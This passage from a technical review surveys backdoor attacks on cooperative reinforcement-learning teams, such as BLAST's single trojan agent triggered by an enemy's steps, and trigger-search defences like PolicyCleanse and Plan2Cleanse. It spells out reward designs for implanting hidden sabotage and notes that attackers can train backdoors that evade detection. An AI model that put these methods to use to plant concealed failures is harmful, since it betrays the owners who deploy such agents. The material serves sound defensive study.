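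A simplified example shows how much concentrating fire matters. Suppose eight soldiers face eight enemies, each soldier does one point of damage per step, each enemy fires one shot per step, and an enemy dies after eight points of damage. If all the soldiers shoot at the same enemy, one enemy dies per step, and the enemies fire $8+7+\dots+1=36$ shots in total. If every soldier picks a different enemy, all eight enemies survive until the eighth step and fire 64 shots, so the soldiers take almost twice as much damage while dealing the same amount.

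### Learning from a shared reward

Cooperative methods usually train agents centrally, with an algorithm that can use the full state of the game, but in play each agent sees only its own surroundings and chooses its own action.

QMIX gives each agent a network that estimates the value of its own actions, and a further "mixing" network combines these estimates into one value for the team. The mixing network can never lower the team's value when one agent's estimate rises, so each agent can simply pick its own highest-valued action. (VDN, an older method, just adds the estimates up.)

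COMA instead trains a central critic, a network that sees the whole state and estimates the value of the team's joint action. It gives each agent credit by comparing that value with what the critic would expect on average if this agent had acted differently and its teammates had not. (MAPPO, another method with a central critic, applies PPO to teams.)

With all of these methods, an agent normally trains alongside teammates that are also trying to win, so it doesn't learn how to respond when one of them stops trying.

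### MARNet: triggers painted on the map

Chen, Zheng and Gong demonstrated an early attack, MARNet, in 2022. *BLAST* (Fang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The trigger is a visual pattern, such as a change to the map. During training, an already trained expert model selects bad actions for the poisoned agents, and the attacker alters the team's reward to encourage those actions. Every agent carries the backdoor and misbehaves as soon as it sees the trigger.

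Yu and colleagues rebuilt MARNet in 2026 to test their defence, using textures as the trigger. Over 1,000 rounds, the trigger cut the win rate of a QMIX team by 78%, from 99.1% to 21.9%, and that of a COMA team by 62%, from 95.1% to 35.7%. These relative drops are within the range of the two-player results of Wang and colleagues.

The two figures are also weak evidence of what a single trojan agent can do. Yu and colleagues do not state how many agents in the team carried the backdoor. They cite MARNet for the claim that poisoning one agent can compromise a whole team, but Fang and colleagues describe MARNet as poisoning every agent.

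### BLAST: one trojan agent and a pacing enemy

Fang and colleagues try to make a team fail by compromising one agent. Their attacker either contributes an agent to a system with several owners or is a contractor who trains the team. In both cases the attacker starts with a clean, fully trained team, freezes every network but one, and retrains that one with altered observations and rewards.

An enemy soldier triggers the backdoor by stepping west, east, west and east over five observations, while its distance from the trojan agent alternates between two narrow ranges. In the other test game, Pursuit, eight agents chase ten evaders across a grid. There, an evader triggers the backdoor by stepping west, south, east and north. The trojan agent uses a recurrent network to recognise the pattern.

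The trigger requires the right distances between the enemy and the trojan agent as well as the right steps. Since the enemy's steps are fixed, the distances will be right only if the trojan agent stands still throughout, as a soldier does while shooting. This makes an accidental trigger unlikely, but it also prevents the attacker from setting off the backdoor whenever they want. In the experiments, a program looked for a visible enemy at the right starting distance, took control of it for the steps and then returned control to the script. Fang and colleagues do not report how often such an enemy was available.

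Once the trigger is complete, the training reward changes for a set number of steps, 20 or 40 depending on the game. In an example battle with eight soldiers a side, the attack ran from step 11 to step 30. The same team without a trigger finished its battle at step 31, so the attack covered almost all of the remaining fight.

#### Rewarding influence on teammates

The altered reward has two parts. One of them measures how far the trojan agent changes what its teammates do next. Call the trojan agent $k$. At each step of the attack period, the attacker saves the state of the simulator, lets agent $k$ take the action that its original clean policy would choose, and records each teammate's next action $a_{i,t+1}$. The attacker then rewinds the simulator, including the memories of the teammates' networks, and replays the step with the same teammate actions but with the action that the trojan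 policy chooses. The teammates now respond with $\hat a_{i,t+1}$, and the reward is the number of teammates whose response changed:

$$r_t^{AD}=\sum_{i\neq k}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat a_{i,t+1}\neq a_{i,t+1}\big]$$

In a team of eight, the measure runs from 0 to 7. Only agent $k$'s action differs between the two runs, so the measure excludes its teammates' influence on agent $k$. Li, Guo and colleagues had introduced this kind of filter for adversarial attacks in *Attacking cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning by adversarial minority influence*.

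Counting changed actions does not distinguish a teammate that wanders into enemy fire from one that merely shoots at a different enemy. The other part of the reward supplies a direction. It pays the trojan agent for bringing its teammates' next observations $\hat o_{i,t+1}$ close to a "failure" observation $o_i^{\mathrm{fail}}$:

$$r_t^{FS}=-\sum_{i\neq k}\big\lVert \hat o_{i,t+1}-o_i^{\mathrm{fail}}\big\rVert_2,\qquad r_t=(1-\lambda)\,r_t^{FS}+\lambda\, r_t^{AD}$$

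The attacker finds the failure observation by recording many games and taking the moment with the lowest team reward. This is crude for StarCraft, because any step in which the team does no damage earns 0 points, the same as a defeat. Fang and colleagues do not explain how they break such ties. A moment when the team does no damage may still be a good enough target.

They rescale both parts to the range of the original reward, which limits the harm to normal play, and set $\lambda$ to 0.5.

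#### Results

Fang and colleagues tested three battles. Each side has eight marines in 8m, three marines in 3m, and two soldiers of one type and three of another in 2s3z. The table gives the team's win rate.

| Battle | Training method | Clean team | One trojan agent, no trigger | One trojan agent, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8m | VDN | 95.6% | 93.7% | 3.1% |
| | QMIX | 96.8% | 93.5% | 4.6% |
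| | MAPPO | 97.5% | 91.6% | 18.4% |
| 3m | VDN | 97.4% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| | QMIX | 98.3% | 95.2% | 0.0% |
| | MAPPO | 97.5% | 94.1% | 13.2% |
| 2s3z | VDN | 95.1% | 93.6% | 4.3% |
| | QMIX | 95.9% | 92.8% | 1.9% |
| | MAPPO | 97.9% | 90.8% | 16.7% |

The attack's success rate, measured as a share of the clean team's win rate, was 81% to 100%. This is the strongest evidence so far that one trojan agent can make a team lose, and the trigger works without editing the agent's input. The MAPPO teams held up somewhat better than the others, but nobody has established why.

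The team's clean win rate falls by a small amount, between 1.5 and 7.1 percentage points. However, the share of games it fails to win more than quadruples in 2s3z with MAPPO, from 2.1% to 9.2%. The increase is much smaller with VDN. Fang and colleagues also tried poisoning between 2% and 20% of the 8m team's training games. Higher rates made the attack more effective but weakened the team when the trigger was absent. The researchers settled on 5% for most of their tests.

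The Pursuit results are training curves rather than final scores. As training went on, the team's reward fell in triggered games and returned to about its original level in clean games.

The experiments with $\lambda$ show how much each part of the reward contributes. For the VDN team in 8m, the failure term alone ($\lambda=0$) gave a success rate of 84.4%, the influence term alone ($\lambda=1$) gave 16.4%, and the even mixture gave 96.7%. The group's earlier version, *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the reversed team reward in place of the failure term, and the pattern was the same:

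| Reward during the attack, 2024 version | VDN | QMIX |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed team reward only | 79.1% | 69.0% |
| Even mixture | 91.6% | 90.7% |
| Influence only | 13.2% | 11.2% |

So distracting teammates does little by itself. Combined with a reward for harming the team, it added between 12 and 22 points.

### A trigger agent inside the team

The trigger agent can also be a teammate. *Backdoor Attacks on Multiagent Collaborative Systems* (Chen, Qiu and Zhang, 2022) trains a QMIX team in which one agent's actions set off backdoors in all the others. The attacker is a training contractor who can change the team's rewards and the agents' choice of actions, but cannot edit observations or read the networks' weights. The trigger agent cooperates until a one-bit signal from the attacker or a timer permits it to start the attack.

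Teammates can only respond to a trigger they can see, and in these games they often cannot see one another. Repeating the trigger would improve the odds but also make it more conspicuous. The trigger agent therefore has to learn when its actions will make a difference, and for this Chen, Qiu and Zhang use two neural networks that turn an observation into a list of numbers. One network, $\bar E$, is random and never changes. The other, $E$, learns to match it on observations from clean games only. The gap between the two is then small for familiar observations and tends to be large for unfamiliar ones:

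$$r^{obs}(o)=\big\lVert E(o)-\bar E(o)\big\rVert_2$$

A small trigger policy decides at each step whether to perform the trigger ($d_t=1$) or not ($d_t=0$). With $N$ agents in the team and $i$ for the trigger agent, its reward is

$$r_t^{tri}=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k\neq i} r^{obs}(o_{k,t+1})-\alpha\, d_t$$

where the cost $\alpha$ is the average gap across the sampled games. The policy learns to perform the trigger when it expects a large effect on what its teammates see, including several steps later.

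Chen, Qiu and Zhang report that a few trigger actions were enough, and that compared with teams attacked by earlier methods, their teams played better without the trigger and collapsed more severely with it. The trigger agent is rewarded for creating situations that don't occur in clean games. This makes the trigger easier for teammates to learn, but probably also easier for an owner to spot.

They considered trying both actions from the same state, as BLAST later did, but rejected the approach. Rewinding greatly complicates a simulator and is impossible outside one, and comparing only the next observations misses delayed effects. Fang and colleagues list this attack as backdooring a single agent, but in the original design the teammates are the trojan agents. A journal version, *Action-Perturbation Backdoor Attacks on Partially Observable Multiagent Systems* (2026), adds a study of defences.

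### Distance triggers and backdoors in pieces

One4All, which Zheng, Li and colleagues published in 2023, also poisons a team through one agent. Yu and colleagues describe its two methods, one that tampers with a single agent's observations and one that tampers with its reward function. According to Fang and colleagues, the trigger is a distance condition. When it is met, the trojan agent takes an action that the attacker chose in advance, and the team fails its task. Another agent can therefore activate the trigger by moving, as on the ring road. Fang and colleagues object that One4All does not account for how agents influence each other, which can weaken an attack through one member.

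An attacker can also split a backdoor among several agents during training. *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (Gao, Zou et al., 2024) studies agents that train separately and periodically average their policies. Each malicious agent hides one fragment of the backdoor in its policy. A fragment is harder to detect than the whole backdoor, and an honest agent assembles the fragments when it averages the policies.

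In Breakout and Seaquest, the assembled backdoor lowered scores about as much as Kiourti and colleagues' attack. The proof is weaker than the title suggests. It bounds the gap between the assembled policy and the intended one by $2LB$, where $L$ limits how sharply the policy can change between nearby states and $B$ limits the size of the triggered states. Two probability distributions over actions differ by at most 2 on the measure used, so the bound is informative only when $LB$ is below 1. The experiments also involve no teamwork, because each agent plays its own copy of a single-player game.

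### Which of these triggers are actions

| Attack | Who carries the backdoor | Trigger | Another agent's action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARNet | Every agent | Texture or pattern on the map | No |
| One4All | One agent | A distance | Only indirectly, since an agent can reach it by moving |
| Gao and colleagues | An honest agent that averaged in the fragments | Pattern added to the observed state | No |
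| BLAST | One agent | An enemy's steps at set distances | Yes |
| Chen, Qiu and Zhang | The trigger agent's teammates | A teammate's actions | Yes |

When *Fox in the Henhouse* applies its attack to team games, the practice partner also triggers the backdoor through its own moves. The evidence for true trigger actions in teams is fairly narrow, because the detailed win rates come from BLAST and its 2024 forerunner, which share some authors, and nobody outside that group has yet published a replication.

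### How the failure spreads

Fang and colleagues looked at individual battles to find out why the whole team loses. After the trigger, the trojan marine walks away from the fight but stays within its teammates' sight. Some teammates move to worse positions or stop shooting in order to move, leaving the others with too little firepower. In the battle shown in the paper, all the teammates die before the trojan marine does. The clean agents also stop focusing their fire, shoot less and move more.

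A likely reason is that each clean agent's observation includes the allies it can see. In training, an ally's decision to move away was usually a good one, so it made sense for the others to follow or adjust. The trojan agent exploits this habit, which normally helps the team perform well.

A simpler explanation would be that a team missing one marine is outnumbered, and that soldiers in a losing battle shoot less because they are retreating or dead. The snapshots cannot rule this out, since they come from single battles. The experiments with $\lambda$ are better evidence, because adding the influence term raised the success rate by 12 points or more. This suggests that misdirecting teammates matters beyond the loss of one marine's fire. The trojan agent trained on influence alone reduced the 8m team's win rate only to about 80%, so a partly distracted marine is not enough to lose most battles.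 Fang and colleagues did not test the obvious control, an agent that stops acting for 20 steps.

Team size also matters. In 3m with VDN, the triggered team's reward fell from 19.64 to 2.73. In 8m it fell from 19.55 to 10.05, and part of that drop is the missing bonus for victory. Both teams nearly always lost, but the seven clean marines in 8m did a good deal of damage first, while the two in 3m did little. No test used more than eight agents, so it is unclear whether one trojan agent could defeat a team of thirty.

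In Pursuit, the spread is also visible in each agent's own reward, which the game records. In a pair of games started from the same random seed, the clean pursuers earned as much as usual until the attack began, then less during it. After the attack ended, most of them took some time to start catching evaders again. Fang and colleagues attribute the delay to the trojan agent having led the clean pursuers to bad positions. A team may therefore need time to recover after its trojan member returns to normal.

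### Teammates that never learn

In BLAST, the attacker freezes the teammates' networks while implanting the backdoor, and the trojan agent learns to mislead those particular networks. Fang and colleagues do not report pairing it with a team from a different training run, which might behave differently. An attacker who contributes an agent to someone else's system may not have copies of the other agents to train with.

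The frozen teammates also cannot adapt. *Model and Method*, a proposal for training-time attacks on cooperative learners, warns that attacks on already trained agents may look stronger than they are, because the learner never anticipated an attacker. A team that kept training through triggered games might learn to ignore a marine that walks away, or to keep fighting without it. But it might also learn to depend less on any partner, which would make its normal play somewhat worse, or pick up bad habits from the trojan agent. None of the experiments on trigger actions in teams measures which of these happens.

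## Finding an unknown trigger by searching for it

An owner can have a team practise on triggered games only if they know the trigger, and someone who has downloaded a policy rarely knows whether it has one. They can instead play against the agent in many different ways and watch for its performance to collapse. Guo and colleagues automated this search for competitive agents with PolicyCleanse, which they believe was the first such method. In May 2026, Chen and colleagues introduced Plan2Cleanse, which needs fewer practice games.

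### What the defender has to work with

Both groups assume a defender who has the suspect agent (the target), a simulator of its game and full control of the opponent. The defender sees the target's observations and rewards but knows nothing about its training. Neither search uses the target's weights, so a defender could run either one on a policy available only through an interface.

Searching for a trigger is difficult because there are so many possible ones. The defender does not know how long the trigger is, and each step consists of several continuous numbers. A 25-step humanoid trigger has 425 of these numbers. Even if each could only be high or low, there would be about $10^{128}$ possible sequences.

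A search is feasible only because the defender does not have to find the exact trigger. In *Backdoor Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, an early version of the PolicyCleanse work, Guo, Li and Liu (2022) randomly perturbed the real trigger actions and played each altered sequence to the trojan agent. The agent still tended to fail, and its failure rate declined smoothly as the perturbations grew. They call these sequences pseudo-triggers. Because the experiment started from the real trigger, it shows that the failure rate changes smoothly near the trigger, but it does not guarantee that a search starting far away will find that region.

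### PolicyCleanse: an opponent trained to make the target lose

PolicyCleanse trains a new opponent, the searcher, against the frozen target. The searcher is a small feed-forward network that learns by PPO. It acts for $N$ steps (40 against ants and 10 against humanoids), then stands still for 50 more while the defender watches the target's reward. The defender waits because a trojan agent takes time to fail. Standing still also helps distinguish a trojan agent from a normal one, because a failing policy keeps failing against an opponent that does nothing, while a normal agent should do well.

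With $R_T^{(t)}$ for the target's reward at step $t$, the searcher's policy $\pi_S$ maximises

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}-\gamma^t R_T^{(t)}+\gamma^N R_S^{(N)}$$

The sum pays the searcher for whatever the target loses while the searcher is acting. The last term depends on the 50 steps of waiting:

$$R_{\mathrm{sum}}=-\sum_{t=N}^{N+49}R_T^{(t)},\qquad R_S^{(N)}=\begin{cases}+1000 & R_{\mathrm{sum}}\ge T\\ -1000 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

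For humanoids, Guo and colleagues replace the threshold $T$ with a simpler test, whether the target falls. For ants, $T$ has to separate a failure from an ordinary bad spell. They collect values of $R_{\mathrm{sum}}$ from the target while its backdoor is inactive and compute for each new value $x$ an anomaly index,

$$\frac{x-\mathrm{median}}{1.4826\times\mathrm{MAD}}$$

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of the collected values from their median. The constant makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations if the values follow a bell curve. An index of 4 or more counts as a failure. If the median were −20 and the MAD 10, for example, the target would have to lose at least 39 points during the wait. A defender cannot be certain that the backdoor stayed inactive while collecting these values, but a few failures in the sample would barely move a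 median.

Until a searcher first makes the target fail, every attempt ends with the same −1,000, so only the small rewards during the first $N$ steps can guide it. The searcher may need a lucky movement to cause that first failure, and from some starting positions it may never find one. Guo and colleagues keep the environment seed (the number that fixes the starting positions and other random details of a game) constant during each search, because a trigger that works from one starting position may fail from another. They then repeat the search with other seeds. In the early version, they estimate that the backdoor can be activated from about 70% of starting states.

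With Wang and colleagues' original trigger, standing still, the 50 steps of waiting would themselves activate the backdoor, so the humanoid should fall whatever the searcher did first. Guo and colleagues did not have this problem because they gave each of their trojan agents a random trigger.

Guo and colleagues tested 50 trojan and 50 benign agents in each of the four set-ups, using 500 environment seeds. Their main measure is the share of seeds on which the search found a pseudo-trigger. After 2,000 training iterations, this share was at least 11.6% for trojan ants and 36.6% for trojan humanoids. The searches found no pseudo-trigger in any benign agent. Since one success on any seed is enough to label an agent as infected, they report that they classified every agent correctly within 2,500 iterations.

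Longer triggers were easier to find. Agents that responded to the trigger by standing still or moving at random often did not lose, so they were harder to find than agents with a fast-failing policy.

### How many seeds are enough

If each seed independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $K$ seeds finds a trigger is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

At a success rate of 11.6% per seed, three seeds find a trigger 31% of the time and 60 seeds more than 99.9% of the time. Yet Guo and colleagues state that three seeds are enough for 100% detection. They base this on a separate test with 50 models, in which they repeatedly drew a few seeds at random and checked whether any had found a trigger. In that test, a single seed succeeded about 80% of the time in three of the four games.

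| Chance per seed | Where the figure comes from | Chance with three seeds | Seeds needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.6% | Lowest result for ants | 31% | 38 |
| 36.6% | Lowest result for humanoids | 75% | 11 |
| 46.7% | Lowest result in the early version | 85% | 8 |
| About 80% | Test with varying numbers of seeds | 99% | 3 |

Only the last row fits the claim, so the three-seed test and the 11.6% probably describe different agents or different amounts of training. The published version added the agents that stand still or move at random, which probably produced the lowest figures. Training time could also matter, since Chen and colleagues associate the 80% with searches of 3,000 episodes, whereas the 11.6% and 36.6% are for 2,000 iterations. Three seeds may well be enough for an agent that fails quickly and reliably, but a defender who does not know which kind of backdoor to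 expect should plan for dozens of seeds.

The formula can also be too optimistic, because it uses the same detection rate for every agent. Suppose that half of a group of trojan agents could be found on 23.2% of seeds and the other half on none. The average would still be 11.6%, but even a search with 500 seeds would find only half the agents.

### Plan2Cleanse: searching a tree of movements

Chen and colleagues search for the trigger without training a searcher. They treat detection as a planning problem and adapt Monte Carlo tree search, the family of methods that Go programs use to look ahead. The root of the tree is a game state, and each branch is an action the opponent might take. Once the target has responded, the simulator computes the next state.

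Each round goes as follows. The program walks down the tree to a promising state and picks a new opponent action there. It then plays the game forward to a fixed depth, up to 60 steps for ants and 10 for humanoids, and records how much the target lost. Finally it updates the value of every action on the path. With $r_t^{(-)}$ for the target's reward with the sign reversed, the update is

$$\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\leftarrow r_t^{(-)}+\gamma\max_{a_{t+1}}\hat Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})$$

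Taking the maximum scores an action by the worst outcome that can follow from it, even if most continuations are harmless. This suits a defender who needs to find only one bad sequence. But a single fluke could inflate the value, so Chen and colleagues replay each candidate to check that it reliably causes the failure.

A wrestler can choose any combination of 17 forces, so the program cannot try every action as it could try every move in a board game. With a fixed probability, it picks an action at random. Otherwise it samples from the Voronoi cell of the most damaging action found so far, which is the set of actions closer to that action than to any other already tried. Suppose an action is a single number between −1 and 1, and the program has tried −0.6, 0.1 and 0.8. If 0.1 did the most damage, the next sample from its cell lies between −0.25 and 0.45. As samples accumulate in a harmful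 region, the cells there shrink and the search becomes finer.

The comparison below uses ten trojan policies per environment, 500 seeds and up to 1,000 episodes per seed. Each figure is the average share of seeds on which a method found a trigger, with its standard deviation. The last three rows are for the simulated mobile-phone network and are grouped by how readily the trojan controller responds to its trigger.

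| Target | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 58.6% ± 23.5 | 59.5% ± 17.5 | 94.6% ± 3.2 |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 3.0% ± 2.1 | 60.9% ± 8.3 | 99.7% ± 1.0 |
| Phone network, high response | 1.3% ± 0.6 | 94.9% ± 1.6 | 93.6% ± 2.7 |
| Phone network, moderate response | 2.0% ± 0.6 | 48.4% ± 20.8 | 90.6% ± 6.5 |
| Phone network, minimal response | 1.5% ± 0.8 | 12.1% ± 13.3 | 73.5% ± 17.8 |

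In the two races, one Plan2Cleanse seed does about as well as three PolicyCleanse seeds. Part of this advantage may come from the budget, because PolicyCleanse has to train a network before it can search well, and Guo and colleagues gave it at least twice as many iterations as it had in this comparison.

Chen and colleagues also report that Plan2Cleanse needs 46 environment steps on average to find a trigger in a humanoid, compared with 765 for PolicyCleanse. For ants, the figures are 384 and 1,296. The humanoid figure is difficult to reconcile with the other results. At ten steps per sequence, Plan2Cleanse would have to find the trigger within about five attempts, before the search tree has had much chance to branch, while random search usually failed in 1,000 attempts. The count may leave out the steps the program uses to play each game forward.

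The method still works with poor reward signals, so a defender who can see only who won could use it. Chen and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, and detection stayed about the same, with no false alarms in 100,000 episodes. When they removed every reward except +1 for a win and −1 for a defeat, the success rate remained close to 100%, although these tests used only 30 seeds.

Tree search needs a simulator that can return to earlier states many times. If the agent uses an LSTM, the defender must also restore its memory or else replay the game from the beginning. An interface that returns only actions may not let the defender restore the memory.

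### What random search found in ants

Random search succeeded on 58.6% of the ant seeds, about as often as PolicyCleanse did. If all seeds are alike, that success rate for searches of 1,000 random sequences implies that roughly one random sequence in 1,100 makes the trojan ant fail. For humanoids, the figure is about one in 33,000.

Neither is what one would expect of a specific trigger. An ant has eight powered joints, so a 25-step trigger consists of 200 numbers. If the ant responded only when every number came within a tenth of its range of the attacker's choice, the chance of a random match would be at best around one in $10^{140}$. The trojan ant must therefore respond to far more movements than the one its attacker chose, so the trigger does not protect the backdoor as a password would.

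Chen and colleagues suggest that the ant's limited range of motion makes accidental triggering more likely. This is plausible and consistent with what Guo and colleagues found when they plotted action sequences by similarity. The real ant trigger lay on the boundary between normal play and the pseudo-triggers, whereas in the humanoid games the pseudo-triggers clustered near the real trigger.

The rule for accepting an ant trigger may also contribute. Chen and colleagues take reference values from 500 random action sequences and call a new sequence a trigger if the target loses unusually badly by comparison. A random sequence will occasionally pass this test by chance, about one time in 32,000 if losses follow a bell curve and more often if extreme losses are more common. The full Plan2Cleanse procedure found no triggers in benign models, which counts against this explanation. But Chen and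 colleagues do not give the number of benign models, and they report no random search on benign ants, which would be the most direct comparison.

In either case, the ant results are weak evidence about how well PolicyCleanse learns. After 1,000 episodes, the trained searcher did no better than one acting at random.

### Triggers in a simulated phone network

O-RAN (open radio access network) is a mobile network design that lets operators combine components from different suppliers, including controllers trained by reinforcement learning. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, the searcher operates one phone and varies the signal measurements it sends. A sequence of measurements counts as a trigger if another phone loses its previously stable connection.

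The abstract's main result, an improvement of more than 61.4 percentage points, comes from the controllers that respond least to their trigger. On these, Plan2Cleanse succeeded on 73.5% of seeds and PolicyCleanse on 12.1%. PolicyCleanse was slightly ahead on controllers that responded readily. The spread of 13.3 points around its 12.1% average suggests that it almost never succeeded on some of the unresponsive controllers. If so, adding seeds would help with some controllers and not others.

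The search does surprisingly well on controllers whose backdoor rarely responds to the planted trigger. Plan2Cleanse may be finding sequences that work better than that trigger. Similarly, Guo and colleagues' ants had 25-step triggers but responded best to 40 steps.

Detection also depends on where the defender runs the test. Chen and colleagues grouped their scenarios by the phones' theoretical maximum connection speed, given their distance from the base station. Far from the station, where that maximum was below 0.5 GB/s, Plan2Cleanse found a trigger on 72% of seeds and PolicyCleanse on 40%. Close to the station, where it was above 5 GB/s, detection was harder and the two methods did about equally well. Chen and colleagues explain that a strong signal masks the trigger's effect. A defender who tests a controller only under good conditions could therefore miss a backdoor that would do most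 harm under bad ones.

### What a pseudo-trigger reveals

A pseudo-trigger is a specific, short and legal sequence of movements that makes the agent fail. A defender can replay it as often as necessary, but it does not identify the attacker's trigger.

For each environment, Chen and colleagues computed the average straight-line distance from one real trigger to 100 sequences that Plan2Cleanse had found, and to 100 sequences from a benign agent.

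| Environment | Real trigger to found sequences | Real trigger to benign sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 1.88 | 2.38 |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 2.51 | 3.70 |
| Phone network, minimal response | 0.78 | 1.11 |

They describe this as strong geometric alignment. The found sequences are consistently closer to the real trigger than the agent's normal movements are, but only by about a fifth for ants and a third for humanoids, which is far from recovering the trigger. The comparison also needs a control of random sequences that do not set off the backdoor. A trained agent's normal movements occupy a small part of the action space, so almost any arbitrary sequence could be closer to an arbitrary trigger than they are.

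Guo and colleagues leave the recovery of exact triggers to future work and note that defenders of image classifiers face the same problem. The pattern those defenders reconstruct often looks different from the attacker's patch but still activates the backdoor. In Sumo, almost any unusual movement made the trojan agents fall, so a pseudo-trigger reveals even less about the trigger the attacker intended.

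A defender who finds one pseudo-trigger also cannot tell how many triggers there are. If an attacker planted two backdoors, a search might find the same one on every seed, because the search moves toward whichever failure is easier to reach. Neither group tested agents with more than one trigger.

### Does a losing sequence mean that someone planted it?

PolicyCleanse uses PPO to train an opponent to make a frozen agent lose, as Gleave and colleagues did. A defender who finds such an opponent might therefore have found an adversarial policy that exploits a weakness nobody planted, rather than a trigger.

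Guo and colleagues give two reasons for thinking otherwise. Their searches never found a trigger in a benign agent, and most of the pseudo-triggers resembled the real trigger more than they resembled normal play. Only researchers who planted the trigger themselves can make the second argument, since an ordinary defender has no real trigger to compare with. Their case rests mostly on the first reason, which depends on how hard they searched.

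If one training iteration is one episode, as Chen and colleagues seem to assume, 2,000 iterations against a humanoid come to about 120,000 steps per search. This is 0.6% of the 20 million steps that Gleave and colleagues used for each adversarial policy. The short acting phase also excludes opponents that win by behaving strangely for a whole game. Under these limits, the search can easily find a planted backdoor but not the natural weaknesses known so far. With a larger budget or a longer acting phase, it would find more trojan agents but could also start to find adversarial policies.

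The search raised no false alarms among 200 benign agents, 50 in each set-up, but that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 1.5% (at 95% confidence). Suppose one published policy in 1,000 contains a backdoor and the search catches all of them. Among 100,000 policies, it would flag 100 trojan agents and, at a 1.5% false-alarm rate, about 1,500 benign ones, so only 6% of the alarms would be genuine. If one policy in ten were compromised, 88% of the alarms would be genuine. The real false-alarm rate may be far lower, but establishing that would take tests on thousands of benign agents.

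The benign agents in the experiment were well trained and came from the same games and training recipe. The humanoid test counts any fall, so it could flag a badly trained policy that has no backdoor but falls within 60 steps. Most of the benign agents also had no memory, unlike the trojan agents, so only the Sumo comparison shows how the search treats a clean LSTM.

How much this matters depends on what the defender wants to know. An owner deciding whether to deploy a robot should reject one that collapses after ten steps of odd movement, wherever the weakness came from. Someone who intends to accuse the supplier needs better evidence, because the robot's behaviour in the search doesn't show that the supplier intended the weakness.

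### Failures that a search can miss

A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence than one that finds a trigger. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that tree search cannot cover the whole action space and may miss rare triggers, and recommend repeating it with several seeds.

Another gap is that their method can start from any state, but the defender has to choose which ones. In Sumo, Wang and colleagues' trigger worked best about 60 steps into the game. A defender who searched only from the opening could miss a trigger that depends on the wrestlers being close together. BLAST's trigger, which requires an enemy at set distances, would probably cause the same problem, and neither method has been tested on it.

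Both searches also look for a large and visible loss. In *Fox in the Henhouse*, a single trigger makes the agents play badly for only a few steps, so watching for 50 steps might reveal nothing unusual. Chen and colleagues note that a defender can search for other outcomes, such as instability or a broken safety rule, but this helps only if the defender has thought of the outcome in advance.

If actions close to the trigger don't partly set off the backdoor, the searches have no signal to follow toward it. This may be why PolicyCleanse did little better than guessing on Guo and Huang's hard-coded attacks. Guo and colleagues found that an attacker who knows about PolicyCleanse and trains against it can make a backdoor that escapes detection, but the backdoor becomes much less effective.

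### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In theory, some backdoors could defeat every practical search. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for supervised learning in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), under standard cryptographic assumptions. One construction can add a backdoor to any model using a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. A tester who can only query the model has no efficient way to find the backdoor. Another construction applies to certain algorithms that learn from randomly generated features. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training, and the backdoor stays undetectable even to someone who has the weights and the training data.

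These theorems do not directly apply to the robot games. They concern classifiers, whose input an attacker can set exactly, while a wrestler can influence its opponent's input only through movement and physics. None of the trigger-action attacks described so far uses cryptography, and trojan agents respond to near misses, whereas a backdoor that checked for a signature would reject one that was almost correct. The theorems do rule out a general guarantee that an efficient test will find every backdoor in every kind of model.

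The way an attacker installs a backdoor may limit how well it can hide. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attacks in which a model learns the rule for recognising a trigger only from the labels of poisoned training examples. If the model can learn the rule this way, a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and obtain a working copy of it. A rule too hard to learn would also be too hard for the attacker's own network. In experiments on four language models, no backdoor was both effective and impossible to reconstruct.

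BackdooRL looks like an attack of this type, with the expert's recorded actions as the labels. The fit is imperfect because the recorded observations also change once the agent begins to fall, and they give the network some information about the trigger. Kaneko's result also assumes that the defender already has examples of triggered inputs and wants to reconstruct the rule behind them. It does not help an owner who has never seen an attack and wants to know whether a backdoor exists, which is the problem that PolicyCleanse and Plan2Cleanse address. A malicious developer can do more than poison examples. Kaneko points out that the known cryptographic backdoors use the randomness of training or the weights, and the developer whom Wang and colleagues describe controls both.

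## Removing the backdoor or blocking it in use

An owner who finds a pseudo-trigger could discard the agent and train a new one, but owners often download agents to avoid training their own. Researchers have tried two kinds of repair instead. Removal changes the network's weights so that the trigger no longer activates the failing policy. Blocking leaves the weights unchanged and keeps the failing policy from controlling the agent during a game.

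Whether a defence removes the backdoor or blocks it in use, the agent should win as often with the trigger as without it and play ordinary games as well as it did before. Some defences even out the two win rates only by making the agent worse at ordinary games.

### Retraining on normal games

The simplest way to attempt removal is to train the agent further on games without a trigger. Wang and colleagues generated 1,000 normal games, trained each trojan agent for 200 epochs and then played another 1,000 games with the trigger. Yu and colleagues later retrained their own BackdooRL agents with PPO. They measure a defence by its mitigation rate, the share of the lost performance that it restores:

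$$\mathrm{MR}=\frac{w_{\mathrm{def}}-w_{\mathrm{trig}}}{w_{\mathrm{clean}}-w_{\mathrm{trig}}}$$

$w_{\mathrm{def}}$ is the defended agent's win rate when the trigger appears, and $w_{\mathrm{trig}}$ and $w_{\mathrm{clean}}$ are the undefended agent's win rates with and without the trigger. A rate of 100% means full recovery. The last two columns below are calculated from the published win rates.

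| Game | Triggered win rate before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Mitigation rate, Wang and colleagues | Mitigation rate, Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 23.8% | 39.0% | 58% | 60% |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 9.9% | 5.0% | −13% | Not tested |
| You Shall Not Pass | 17.0% | 23.8% | 21% | 31% |
| Sumo (humanoids) | 10.9% | 22.5% | 67% | 70% |

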